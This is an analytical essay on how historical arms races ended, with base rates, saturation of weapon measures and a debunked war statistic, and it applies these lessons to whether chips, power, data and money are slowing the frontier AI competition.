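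| Rivals | Force | Years | Length | Numbers or quality | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Britain | naval | 1840–66 | 26 | quality | faded out |
| France, Germany | land | 1874–94 | 20 | numbers | faded out |
| Britain, France and Russia | naval | 1884–1904 | 20 | numbers | faded out |
| Argentina, Chile | naval | 1890–1902 | 12 | both | agreement |
| Britain, Germany | naval | 1898–1912 | 14 | both | faded out |
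| France, Germany | land | 1911–14 | 3 | numbers | war |
| Britain, United States | naval | 1916–30 | 14 | both | agreement |
| Japan, United States | naval | 1916–22 | 6 | both | agreement |
| France, Germany | land | 1934–39 | 5 | numbers | war |
| Soviet Union, Germany | land | 1934–41 | 7 | numbers | war |
| Germany, Britain | air | 1934–39 | 5 | both | war |
| United States, Japan | naval | 1934–41 | 7 | numbers | war |
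| Soviet Union, United States | nuclear | 1946– | 40 by 1987 | mainly quality | unfinished |

(The lengths here follow from the dates. The federation printed 3 and 5 years for Germany's land races with France and the Soviet Union in the 1930s, which look like slips.)

Of the twelve finished races, five ended in war, three by agreement and four by fading out. The races that ended in war lasted about 5 years on average, those that ended by agreement about 11, and those that faded out 20. A box beside the federation's table lists five races as having faded out, but the table shows only four. The box also gives their average length as 20 years, whereas counting the unfinished nuclear race as the fifth would raise it to 24, so the five is probably a mistake.

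These lengths fit Huntington's view that an arms race is most dangerous at the start, when the challenged state may attack before the balance shifts, or respond late and try frantically to catch up. If the race gets past that period without war, both sides come to expect regular increases, and over time they settle their quarrel or one of them accepts defeat. But four of the five races on the list that ended in war ended in World War II. All four began in 1934, after aggressive governments had come to power in Germany and Japan, and those governments may explain the outbreak of war better than how long the races had been running.

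### A base rate of one in three

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which something happened. For fading out it is 4 in 12, or 33 per cent. With so few cases, chance could easily have moved that figure a long way. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives a 95 per cent interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. With p = 1/3 and n = 12, the interval runs from about 14 to 61 per cent. A world in which one race in seven fades out could have produced this list, and so could one in which three in five do.

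The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula treats the twelve races as independent and they were not. Germany took part in six of them and Britain in five. The two naval races that began in 1916 ended in the same series of treaties. If we count the Second World War and the naval treaties once each, there are eight separate endings, and half of them were by fading out.

The dates are a bigger problem. Four of the five races on the list that had ended by 1912 faded out, and none of the seven that ended later did. If the twelve endings had fallen in random order, all four fades would have been among the first five only about one time in a hundred. Patterns are easy to find afterwards, but Huntington's account of alliances offers a reason for this one. A state that can gain security from an ally has less need to keep building arms, and he thought that European states before 1914 still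 relied heavily on allies to balance their rivals. He also thought that armaments had probably become relatively more important since 1918. Two of the four fades came as alliances changed, one when France found an ally in Russia in the early 1890s and the other when Britain settled its disputes with both countries after 1904.

Adding races does not change the result much. The Cold War race has ended since 1987, with treaties but also with the end of the quarrel, so it could be counted as fading out or not. The base rate is then 5 in 13 (38 per cent) if it is, or 4 in 13 (31 per cent) if it is not. Huntington also left out smaller contests, such as the ironclad race between Austria and Italy from 1860 to 1885, and the dreadnought race among Brazil, Argentina and Chile, which began in 1907 and lasted until the First World War cut off the supply of ships. If both of these faded out, the share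 among finished races, excluding the Cold War, is 6 in 14, or 43 per cent.

### How many of the four were saturation

Most of these four races faded out for reasons other than saturation. France conceded Britain's lead at sea in the 1860s. Britain's race with France and Russia ended because the colonial quarrel ended and Japan had sunk much of the Russian fleet. Germany accepted the British ratio in 1913, which was a concession or perhaps a tacit agreement.

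The remaining case is the Franco-German land race. After 1893, Germany believed its army was strong enough, which comes close to saturation, but tensions had also eased.

On a strict count, none of the twelve races ended by saturation, and on a generous count one did (8 per cent). Twelve races are too few to show that saturation is very rare, since the upper end of the Wilson interval is 24 per cent for no cases and 35 per cent for one. But they do make it hard to argue that arms races usually end this way.

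Rivals whose race faded out often began another. France and Britain were racing at sea again 18 years after their earlier race faded in 1866, this time with Russia on the French side. France and Germany resumed their land race after 17 years, and it ended in the First World War. Britain and Germany fought in the same war and then raced in the air from 1934, 22 years after their naval race had faded. Agreement did no better for Japan and the United States, which were racing again 12 years after the Washington Treaty.

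### Later lists of arms races

Political scientists have since built bigger datasets, mostly to find out whether arms races cause wars. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 and checked whether both sides had been arming rapidly beforehand. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes that came after a race, and in only 3 of the other 71. Critics objected that Wallace had counted each pair of states in the world wars as a separate case. Paul Diehl corrected for this in 1983 and counted a race only if both sides had raised military spending by an average of at least 8 per cent a year over the three years before the dispute. He found that only 3 of 12 such disputes led to war.

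We can't learn from either study how often races fade out, because both start from disputes and so omit races that died down without one. In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem by starting from rivalries instead. They used William Thompson's catalogue of pairs of states that regarded each other as threatening enemies, and looked for periods when both sides' spending or troop numbers rose by at least 8 per cent a year for three years running. This method shows when each race ended, because growth drops below the threshold, but not why. Thompson's catalogue records when each rivalry ended, but the hostility may have lasted for decades after the arming stopped.

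A fixed threshold can also exclude races that historians take for granted. From 1905 to 1914, Germany's naval budget grew by an average of about 8.3 per cent a year and Britain's by about 3.1 per cent. Under an 8 per cent rule applied to those averages, the Anglo-German naval race would not count as a race because Britain's budget grew too slowly.

Coe and Dalton (2023) observe that, apart from a surge of interest during the Cold War, scholars of conflict have largely neglected arming, arms races and arms control. They suspect that war seems more deserving of attention because arming kills nobody. That may be why researchers have studied how races begin and whether they lead to war much more closely than how they end.

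*To Arms Control or Not* (2010) asks why the Soviet Union and the United States negotiated over arms for decades while Britain and France, racing at sea in the nineteenth century, never did. It tests three explanations: whether the rivals had a standard for comparing forces, how good their intelligence was, and how closely the arms competition was tied to the rest of their diplomacy. Only the last explained much of the difference. The Anglo-French naval race was largely separate from the two countries' wider relations, so they had little occasion to bargain over it. The study warns that its two cases do not represent arms races in general. If its explanation is right, whether a race ends by agreement or fades out depends partly on how closely the rivals tie arms to the rest of their diplomacy, and not just on the value of additional weapons.

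The same study describes two situations between negotiated limits and no diplomacy at all. Rivals may hold back informally, or they may talk and fail to agree. The federation's three outcomes don't cover either situation. The Anglo-German naval race is arguably an example of both.

### The claim of 1,587 arms races

According to a far larger count that has circulated for decades, there were 1,587 arms races between 600 BC and 1960, and all but ten ended in war. Another version gives 1,656 races since 650 BC, with only 16 exceptions. If either were true, fewer than one race in a hundred would have ended peacefully, leaving almost no examples of fading out.

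The number 1,587 almost certainly comes from a piece of fiction. It is credited to the Canadian Army Journal (1961), whose masthead describes it as a quarterly for keeping officers up to date on military trends, so it was not a place where historians published research.

*Policy folklists and evolutionary theory* (O'Neill, 2014) traces a set of such statistics that usually appear together: 14,531 wars, 3.6 billion dead, 8,397 peace treaties and 1,696 arms races. Two Dutch researchers had already traced the figures for treaties and years without war to a tract published in Paris in 1864, whose author made up the number of peaceful years.

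The modern version comes from Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*. In 1954 he wrote a story about a computer called Deciding Dan, which an international team of scientists had programmed to study war. Cousins altered some of the old figures, invented others and labelled the story "fanciful". In 1960 a newspaper in Rio de Janeiro ran a Portuguese translation, which the US army mission in Brazil translated back into English for the army's journal, *Military Review*. The label was lost somewhere along the way, and *Military Review* printed the figures as fact.

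Other publications soon repeated the figures. Time's *On War as a Permanent Condition* credited the count of 14,531 wars to a Norwegian statistician's computer and gave the average as 2.6135 a year. RAND's *The great statistics of wars "hoax"* exposed the story as a fantasy that editors had spread around the world, but it kept circulating. O'Neill found related figures in more than 800 books. People could cite such a long record of wars to argue either for disarming or for buying more weapons.

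O'Neill does not discuss the figure of 1,587, so the last link is a guess. But the figure is close to his 1,696, has no known author or method, and stops in 1960, the year the story appeared in Rio. An officers' magazine could easily have taken it from *Military Review*.

Nobody could honestly count how many past arms races ended by fading out, because most states of the past 2,600 years left no usable record of their weapons, and any total depends on a rule for deciding when one race stops and another starts. Huntington thought arms races in his sense were rare before 1789. A warship of 1850 was not fundamentally different from one of 1650, so states had few chances to build better weapons, and their societies could not shift much of their wealth and manpower into larger forces. States also often had only a vague idea of what their rivals were building.

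The claim that only ten of 1,587 arms races ended without war also does not fit the races we can check. At that rate, a list of twelve races would include fewer than 0.1 peaceful endings on average, but Huntington's list of twelve includes seven.

### Why races over quality seldom finish

Huntington thought that a race in numbers was more likely than a race in quality to reach a definite end, whether by war, agreement or victory. He compared a race in numbers to a marathon that stops when a runner is exhausted, or when the one about to fall behind pulls out a gun. A race in quality was, to him, more like a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a new starting line, and so "always beginning, never ending".

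A lead in the number of weapons takes years and money to build and is rarely lost, but Huntington wrote that a lead in their quality comes from discovery and luck and always disappears. Separate laboratories tend to solve the same problem at about the same time. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and a hydrogen weapon ten months after. New weapons also take years to get from design to mass production, which gives a rival time to find out about them and start its own.

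Each innovation therefore gives the weaker side another chance. By 1912 Britain had a lead in dreadnoughts that Germany could not overcome. Huntington argued that if Germany had introduced a "super-Dreadnought" in 1909, Britain would have had to build its lead again from the start. A race to innovate also need not cost more in total, so taxpayers have less reason to demand that it stop.

In the federation's coding, six races were about numbers alone, of which four ended in war and two faded out. Another six involved quality to some degree, of which one ended in war, three ended by agreement and two faded out. So races of numbers did end in war more often, but fading out was equally common in both groups. The sample is tiny, and the people who sorted the races knew how each had ended. A more telling fact is that only two of the thirteen races were mainly about quality, and they were the two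 longest. These were the Anglo-French naval race and the Soviet-American nuclear race.

Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, pointed out in the same issue that one side could end such a race by declining to compete. The Soviet Union already had a deterrent that no American weapon could take away. It could give up parts of the technological competition, he wrote, and only specialists would much care. Stone was describing sufficiency. The nuclear race was over within five years, but the Soviet Union ended it by settling its quarrel with the West, so his suggestion was never properly tested.

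### Counting measures instead of races

If every innovation starts a new contest, a single measure is more likely to saturate than a whole race. The table covers the main measures from the naval, air and nuclear rivalries, along with submarine speed, tank weight and two measures of missile performance that have kept improving.

| Measure | Stopped growing | Highest level in service or test | What stopped it | Saturation? |
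|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of wooden warships | about 1858 | 335 feet | strength of timber | no, iron hulls soon passed it |
| Thickness of warship armour | about 1881 | 24 inches | better steel | partly |
| Battleship weight | 1922, then 1942 | 64,000 tons | treaty, then war | no |
| Aircraft carrier weight | about 1975 | 100,000 tons | size of the aircraft | partly, with no close rival |
| Fighter top speed | by about 1970 | Mach 2.8 | cost, heat, better missiles | yes |
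| Submarine speed | about 1970 | 44.7 knots | noise, cost | yes |
| Tank weight | about 1944 | about 70 tonnes | bridges, transport | yes |
| Yield of the largest bomb | 1961 | 50 megatons | wasted energy | yes |
| Total yield, United States | 1960 | 20,491 megatons | smaller, more accurate weapons | partly, on one side |
| Missile launchers, United States | 1967 | 1,710 | low value of the next missile | partly, on one side |
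| Warheads, both superpowers | 1986 | about 63,000 | end of the Cold War, treaties | no |
| Warheads, China | until about 2020 | low 200s, now about 620 | minimum deterrence | no, growth resumed |
| Range of air-to-air missiles | still growing | about 300 km | – | no |
| Accuracy of long-range missiles | still improving | about 100 metres | – | no |

The race for submarine speed ended much as the race for fighter speed did. Nuclear reactors let submarines run fast under water for as long as their crews could stand it, and around 1970 the Soviet K-222 reached 44.7 knots on trials. But a submarine at that speed is so noisy that enemies can detect it from far away, and its own sonar picks up very little. By the same cube rule as for battleships, going from 30 knots to 45 takes about 3.4 times as much engine power. The Soviet navy built one K-222 and seven of the smaller Alfa class, which could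 reach about 41 knots. The Soviet and American navies then concentrated on making submarines quieter, and no later class has matched the K-222's speed.

Tanks reached their greatest weight during the Second World War. Germany's Tiger II weighed about 70 tonnes, and its experimental Maus weighed 188, too much for almost any bridge. After the war the American, British and Soviet armies kept heavy tanks of 50 to 65 tonnes, but dropped them once a medium tank could carry an equally powerful gun. The American M1 started at about 54 tonnes in 1980 and grew heavier with each upgrade, reaching about 67. In 2023 the US Army cancelled the next upgrade and chose to design a lighter tank. Meanwhile, designers had worked on layered armour, better ammunition and night sights.

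Missiles had no comparable stopping point. American long-range missiles of the early 1960s typically missed by more than a kilometre, while by 1990 the Trident II missed by about 100 metres. The first air-to-air missiles reached a few kilometres, and Russia's R-37M has a reported range of around 300 kilometres. Better accuracy let a smaller warhead destroy the same target, and longer range let pilots fire from a safer distance, so further improvements remained worth buying.

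Wooden warships show that a physical limit may last only until a new material replaces the old one. HMS *Mersey* and HMS *Orlando*, British frigates of the late 1850s, were so long that their seams opened under the strain. According to AI Impacts, wooden ships could not have grown much larger. But in 1860 the iron-hulled *Warrior* displaced 9,180 tons, against 7,000 for the largest wooden line-of-battle ship, a jump equal to about 59 years of growth at the earlier pace.

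A smooth growth curve does little to help predict a plateau. AI Impacts found that one simple curve fits the tonnage of Britain's largest warships well from the seventeenth century onwards, but the curve reaches infinity in about 1869. Growth had to slow, but engineering was not the first limit. The civilian steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, displaced 32,160 tons, which no battleship matched until the First World War. It was also a commercial failure. Its first voyage to America brought in $120,000, when its owners had expected $700,000.

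Four of the fourteen measures saturated fairly clearly, and four more partly saturated. In each of the four clear cases, the rivals kept competing over something else. On this evidence, measures saturate quite often, but saturation does little to end the rivalry.

### Selection bias and the choice of cases

Neither count is a random sample. Anyone looking for saturation will think first of fighter speed and bomb yield because they stopped rising, and will easily overlook measures that never stopped, such as radar range or the number of military satellites. Adding enough of those could push the share that saturated as far below 4 in 14 as one liked. The list shows that saturation happens, but its percentage means very little.

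Huntington's list has the opposite bias, because under his definition a state that aims for a fixed amount is not racing. Britain sized its battleship fleet against its rivals' fleets but its cruiser fleet by the extent of its empire, so its cruisers would not count. In 1956 American air policy aimed at a "sufficiency of airpower" to devastate the Soviet Union, whatever the size of the Soviet air force. If two rivals both decided early that they had enough, the list would omit them, though they would be the best examples of self-limitation. China's small arsenal was left out in this way for decades.

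The list also omits some rivalries that led to war almost immediately. Huntington writes that Egypt began rebuilding its forces with Soviet arms in 1956, and that Israel attacked partly to settle matters before Egypt grew stronger. War ended that contest before it could become an arms race, and including it would lower the share that faded out.

Leaving out unfinished races creates a different bias, making war look more common than it is. Races that fade out take about four times as long as races that end in war, so the races still running at any moment are more likely to be the slow kind. Huntington's nuclear race was unfinished in 1958 and still in 1987, so neither count of endings could include it. India and Pakistan's nuclear competition is unfinished today. Plateaus have the same problem, because a flat measure may start rising again, as the calibre of British battleship guns did after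 about fifteen years.

The answer depends most on the reference class, the set of past cases chosen as comparable. Different selections from the same twelve races give very different answers.

| Reference class | Finished races | Faded out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finished races | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| Second World War and naval treaties counted once each | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Ended by 1912 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
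| Ended after 1912 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| Lasted more than ten years | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Ended within seven years | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Numbers only | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Some competition in quality | 6 | 2 | 33% |

Some of these classes are no use for forecasting because they depend on how long a race eventually lasts, and nobody in the fifth year knows whether it will reach a twentieth. Forecasters can use the fact that a race has already lasted ten years, because all the wars on the list came within seven. The classes based on dates are harder to judge. The four old cases are weak evidence about modern rivalries if fading out depended on a European system of shifting alliances, but they are still relevant if the seven later races ended differently mainly because of Hitler and the naval conferences.

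The list includes one rivalry between nuclear powers, and that race had not ended when the federation classified it. States ran all thirteen races, so the list has no example of a race in which private companies build the weapon and compete with one another as well as with foreign rivals.

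## Whether cost and physical limits are slowing the AI competition

Frontier AI developers compete mainly over what their models can do, but also over chips, training compute, money and electric power. Growth in the supply of chips has slowed since 2023, and the compute behind each model seems to have grown little at one leading company. The models have nevertheless been improving faster than before. Training compute is the likeliest part of this competition to have saturated, and developers have found cheaper ways to improve their models. Shortages of chips and money already constrain developers, but they still want more chips.

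### What the developers compete over

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant, and the figures end before Nvidia recorded any sales of its newest chips, the Rubin generation.

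*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the total computing power of all AI chips, old and new, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That average includes the jump of 2023. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will gradually slow to that rate, because recent chips make up most of the total.

The largest single data centre has also grown about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI puts the record at 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024 and 1.1 million in July 2026, at Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. No site on its list would break that record until October 2027, when a Google site should reach 2 million. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million in January 2028, 3.4 times the July 2026 record. At the earlier pace, the record would have reached about 6.5 million by then. The list may be missing projects that companies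 have not yet revealed, so the slowdown could turn out smaller.

Training compute is harder to follow because companies rarely publish it. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That run was still the largest known in the spring of 2026. At fivefold annual growth, the largest run by then would have been more than three times that size.

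In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that outsiders' estimates have typically been too high. A widely used outside estimate for GPT-4, in 2022, is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If that estimate is right, those Claude models used less than five times as much compute as a model from four years earlier.

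Spending has not paused. Anthropic paid nearly $10 billion for computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Much of this money pays for research and for running models for customers. Epoch AI found from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute, which would make changes in that division easier to see.

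Power use grows with the number of chips. In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes (The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). By July Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compared the power draw to New York state's.

AI capability has no natural unit, so METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures it by time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and the best public models had reached 27 hours.

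| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | since 2024 |
| Computing power of all AI chips | 3.3-fold | since 2022 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold | since August 2024 |
| Compute spending, OpenAI | 3-fold | recent years |
| Compute spending, Anthropic | 4-fold | since 2023 |
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5-fold | since 2020 |
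| Time horizon | 10-fold | latest estimate, November 2026 |

The growth in time horizon is less certain than the table suggests. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation, but that a model's horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could therefore be anything from 12 to 62. Fithian (2026) shows in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

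The tasks are also skewed towards work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful. In November Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). The tenfold growth therefore describes software and similar tasks much better than it describes work that depends on judgement.

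### The scaling "wall" of 2024

In late 2024 many people in the industry concluded that bigger training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as maths problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. That November, news reports described OpenAI's next large model as a smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

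OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests to put models from different years on a single scale. GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-4.5 2.09, so GPT-4.5 was a real improvement. But o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, scored 2.28. It was one of the first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

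The doubts lasted well into 2025. That August ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, observed that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had brought no very large jumps. The same post put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 135 days in 2025, down from 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. Capability was already speeding up, without any single dramatic model. (The latest figure, 3.6 months, is about 110 days.)

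Other measures show the same pattern. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a similar scale that combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*).

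Comparing two OpenAI models shows how much of the gain in capability came after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, but scored 127 and 149 on capability (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). At 6 points a year, that 22-point gain would have taken almost four years.

Progress in pretraining then sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The data come from one company and one kind of text, and the steeper part covers less than a year, so the new rate may not last.

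Pretraining was improving slowly in 2024, and some people concluded that AI had hit a wall. The models kept improving anyway, and by 2026 pretraining had picked up again too. Its plateau ended after a few years, much as the calibre of British battleship guns started rising again after fifteen years.

### How capability can speed up while hardware slows

Ho and colleagues describe a model's capability C with a simple formula:

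C = k ln F + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability a given proportional increase in compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Based on three families of Meta's Llama models, k is estimated at 0.168, and b is estimated to have risen by about 0.3 a year at the frontier. Each year a developer can therefore reach the same capability with about a sixth of the compute needed the year before, since e^(0.3/0.168) is about six. This estimate of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is rough, and the gain ranges from nothing to fiftyfold across the three families.

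Since C depends on the logarithm of F, a sixfold gain in efficiency improves a model as much as six times the compute would, and the two gains multiply. Ho and colleagues also find that each additional unit of C is associated with a time horizon about 40 times as long. The cases below assume that the formula still holds for 2026 models and that better reinforcement learning counts as an algorithmic improvement. The cases in which compute growth slows also assume that training compute grows only as fast as chip sales.

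| Case | Growth in training compute | Gain in efficiency | Combined | Rise in C per year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at their earlier pace | 5× | 6× | 30× | 0.57 | 4.0 months |
| Compute slows | 2.5× | 6× | 15× | 0.45 | 5.0 months |
| Compute stops growing | 1× | 6× | 6× | 0.30 | 7.5 months |
| Compute slows, algorithms speed up | 2.5× | 16× | 40× | 0.62 | 3.6 months |

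At the earlier pace, the formula gives a rise close to the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured. Halving the growth factor for compute lengthens the doubling time by only a month. With no growth in compute, the time horizon would still triple every year. Efficiency would have to improve about 16-fold a year for the doubling time to fall to METR's 3.6 months while compute grows only 2.5-fold. That is nearly three times the central estimate, though well inside the range.

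Algorithms seem to have been the main source of progress at Anthropic. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall progress to it. In the worked example, algorithms supply about 53 per cent of the gain at the earlier pace of algorithmic progress and about 75 per cent once that pace increases.

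However, algorithmic progress depends on chips. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need compute, so slower growth in chips could slow algorithmic progress after a delay. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Reinforcement learning may also have had a one-time boost. It began as a tiny share of training compute, so developers could multiply it many times without buying many more chips. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

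### Saturation of training compute, or substitution

Training compute per model most closely follows the pattern of fighter speed. It has apparently risen little at Anthropic, even though the companies are still rivals and no agreement limits them. Better algorithms and reinforcement learning replaced bigger training runs, much as missiles and stealth replaced speed.

But saturation also requires that a developer could have made the next run bigger and decided it was not worth the cost, and no company has published a decision like McNamara's refusal to buy the F-12B. Kaplan's figure covers most, but not all, of the 2026 Claude models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Anthropic may have used an unusually large amount of compute for Claude Mythos, which costs about five times more than earlier models. If so, the company still found a bigger run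 worthwhile. Todd adds that a developer cannot keep repeating such a jump, because it brings forward capabilities that would have come later. A company may also keep a run small because it needs the chips for customers, in which case a larger supply of chips would lead to larger runs.

Substitution is easier to establish. Compute now goes to experiments, reinforcement learning and running AI agents, which carry out long tasks for users, as well as to large pretraining runs. Chips have changed to suit these uses. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Raw computing power counts only operations per second, but agents also depend heavily on memory and the connections between chips.

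A formal limit would probably push the competition the same way. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers commit not to pass certain levels of pretraining loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks loss is a much better basis for such limits than compute, because so much of the speed-up seems to come from efficiency. But Lorica reports that Anthropic warns a cap on pretraining would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning and to use the waiting time to find better training methods. The Washington Treaty similarly shifted naval competition into cruisers.

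### Power

Training one very large model takes a great deal of electricity, usually in one place. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that a campus drawing 1 to 5 gigawatts in 2030 could support a training run of between 10²⁸ and 3 × 10²⁹ operations, which is 20 to 600 times the size of the largest known run. If the largest run grows fivefold a year from the middle of 2025, power would start to limit training between 2027 and 2029.

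Developers have several ways to postpone that date. The first campuses of about 1 gigawatt were running by 2026, four years earlier than the estimate required. Each generation of chips does more work per watt, and a developer can spread one training run across several sites. A company that trains its best models with 10²⁶ operations uses a hundredth of the lower figure, so power mainly limits how many customers it can serve and how many experiments it can run. The time utilities take to connect new data centres then slows the buildup but does not cap it.

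### Chips

The shortage of chips is already affecting products. In 2026 Anthropic told subscribers that they would use up their limits faster at peak hours, and OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while four million developers a week used its coding assistant (Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*). In May, Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, was growing much faster than supply.

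Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, shipped 2 million H100 equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, double the amount it shipped in the second (Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*). The number of chips rose by about 65 per cent, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips. This is only one quarter from one supplier, but it is a reason to doubt that sales growth will keep falling.

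A chip shortage is the opposite of saturation, because companies that ration service to their customers would buy more chips if they could. When chip factories are the constraint, measured growth may slow and then speed up again as soon as the factories expand.

China's limit is partly political, because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. About 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. A rival that falls behind because its opponent blocks its supplies has a strong reason to build its own factories, and it has neither conceded nor decided that it has enough.

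### Data

Pretraining needs text, and the supply of human writing is limited. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human writing was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that datasets were doubling about every eight months (Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026)). At that rate, a developer that started with 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would reach 300 trillion in 2027.

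If developers are running short of training text, the shortage has not yet slowed improvement in their models. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell fastest in 2026, the first year in which the shortage might have begun. Reinforcement learning also generates its own training data, because a model can attempt a programming problem thousands of times and a computer can check each attempt.

This works less well when nobody can check the answer quickly, as with the evaluations that METR asked models to design. Reliable feedback is scarce for such tasks, and more public text would not supply it. A data limit would probably show up first as uneven progress, with fast gains in coding and mathematics and slower ones in work that takes months to judge.

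### Money and revenue

In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. To keep raising their investment, the companies would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. Data centres are also getting more expensive. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, with about 700,000 H100 equivalents, cost about $35 billion. At the same price per H100 equivalent, Hyperion's 3.7 million would cost about $185 billion, although newer chips should bring that down.

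Anthropic is spending on compute at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. If that rate kept quadrupling every year, it would pass $600 billion by the autumn of 2028. Hardly any company could raise that much, so growth in spending will almost certainly slow within two or three years. Even if growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, the largest developers would still spend more every year, and efficiency gains would let them do more with each dollar.

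The harder limit may be revenue, because lenders and shareholders will want their money back. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans thinks that model makers are on their way to becoming low-margin suppliers of a commodity. He attributes the shortage of early 2026 to sudden demand in essentially one use, software development. According to Epoch AI, the price of a given level of performance has been falling 9- to 900-fold a year, so a developer can charge a high price only while its model is ahead. That pushes each company to keep training better models, even when the industry would earn more by slowing down.

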